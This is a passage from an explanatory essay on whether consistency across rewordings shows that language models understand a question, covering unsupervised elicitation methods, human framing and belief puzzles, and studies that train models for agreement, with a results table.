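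Internal Coherence Maximization, the method by Wen and colleagues described earlier, is a more ambitious reply that Burns helped develop. Its labels must also predict one another, and its success shows that a richer condition can work well. But the same study includes a human example of consistency without accuracy. The five people who guessed which blog posts men had written never contradicted themselves, yet they were right on only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs.

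*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* attributes the accuracy to the pretrained model. According to its main theorem, coherence is a good guide when that model already closely approximates the process that generates the right answers. The theorem assumes that the learner also has some correct labels, and the extension to learning with none is only a conjecture. This account is compatible with the proofs against CCS because it does not attribute the accuracy to the condition itself.

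Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise the tests with distracting patterns described earlier, along with two further difficulties, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When they mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, some methods learned to separate mathematics from politics, and one labelled every liberal opinion as correct. Methods also did badly at spotting malicious computer commands, partly because they picked up on features such as length. No method was reliable on all the challenges. People would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against, so such failures could easily go unnoticed.

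### Is consistency even necessary?

Defenders of consistency tests often argue that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, so failing a test rules out understanding, though passing proves little. Jiang and Zhai base their test on a version of this idea. It has a logical basis, since a model that gives different answers to two questions with the same single right answer must have got at least one wrong.

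But people who understand a question also answer it inconsistently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% of a second group preferred the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would die. The participants presumably understood that 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths.

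That example concerns a preference, which has no correct answer, but wording also affects answers to factual questions. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people said two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They failed to use knowledge they had, which again illustrates the distinction between competence and performance.

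A careful thinker can be inconsistent too. In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard that Londres is pretty. Pierre later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, but never discovers that London and Londres are the same city, so he agrees that "Londres est jolie" and denies that "London is pretty". He contradicts himself by the standard of a translation test, but he understands both sentences and has reasoned well from what he knows.

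Understanding can't require perfect consistency, because nobody is perfectly consistent. A more plausible requirement is that someone who understands a rule should usually apply it correctly in different wordings, make more mistakes when a problem is long or confusing, and recognise a mistake when shown it. For example, people who fall for the Moses question see the problem as soon as someone mentions Noah.

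Testing this weaker requirement takes a human comparison, which the ordering study doesn't have. Failing a problem that involves 1,024 people is weak evidence against understanding if most people would fail it too. GPT-5-mini's results on lists of eight are stronger evidence. It got only 75.5% of the original versions and 79.5% of the equivalent ones right, and gave conflicting answers on 31% of pairs. Most adults could solve those problems with a pencil and a few minutes, though the model had to answer at once.

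### Training for agreement

If consistency is evidence of understanding, it may stop being so once developers train for it. *RoParQ* tests one such training method by fine-tuning three small models on multiple-choice questions and their paraphrases, with instructions to restate each question, write another paraphrase, and check that the same option is still correct.

The resulting consistency scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the table converts them back to the average spread in a model's accuracy across three wordings of a question. A smaller spread means more consistency. Values from before training are to the left of each arrow.

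| Model and subject | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

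After training, Llama became more consistent but less accurate on mathematics, and Mistral did the opposite. Before training, Mistral had a much smaller spread in mathematics than Llama, even though it was right less than half as often. A question has no spread if the model gets every wording wrong, so the score treats it the same as a question the model gets right in every wording.

Llama's large gains may be partly an effect of how *RoParQ* chose its questions. It kept only those that the original Llama model had answered perfectly in only one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to that model would tend to make it more consistent on those questions. The other two models, which played no part in the selection, changed much less. The trained models also had a prompt that told them to paraphrase and check, while the original models had an ordinary one. Without a test of the original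 models on the new prompt, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training.

Jiang and Zhai tried to train Qwen3.5-9B for consistency more directly. They fine-tuned it on pairs of equivalent problems, with an added penalty for disagreement, but held back problems about "in front of" and "behind". The model reached 100% accuracy on the relations it was trained on, but its agreement on the two held-back relations rose only from 57.3% to 58.3%.

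Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for agreement, worked much better. Accuracy on the original versions of the held-back problems rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, and agreement rose to 73.3%. But the program's reward scaling had cancelled out the bonus, so the model became more consistent because it was rewarded for correct answers. When the researchers fixed the scaling, the bonus raised agreement on other held-back relations by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, no more than the usual difference between runs with different random seeds.

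Training also improved the model's consistency on repeated prompts more than on reworded ones. The model gave the same answer to a repeated prompt 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%, so a tester who only repeated questions would have greatly overestimated the progress. The training problems had at most 128 people. On lists of 256 or more, the model's two answers agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often it said "yes".
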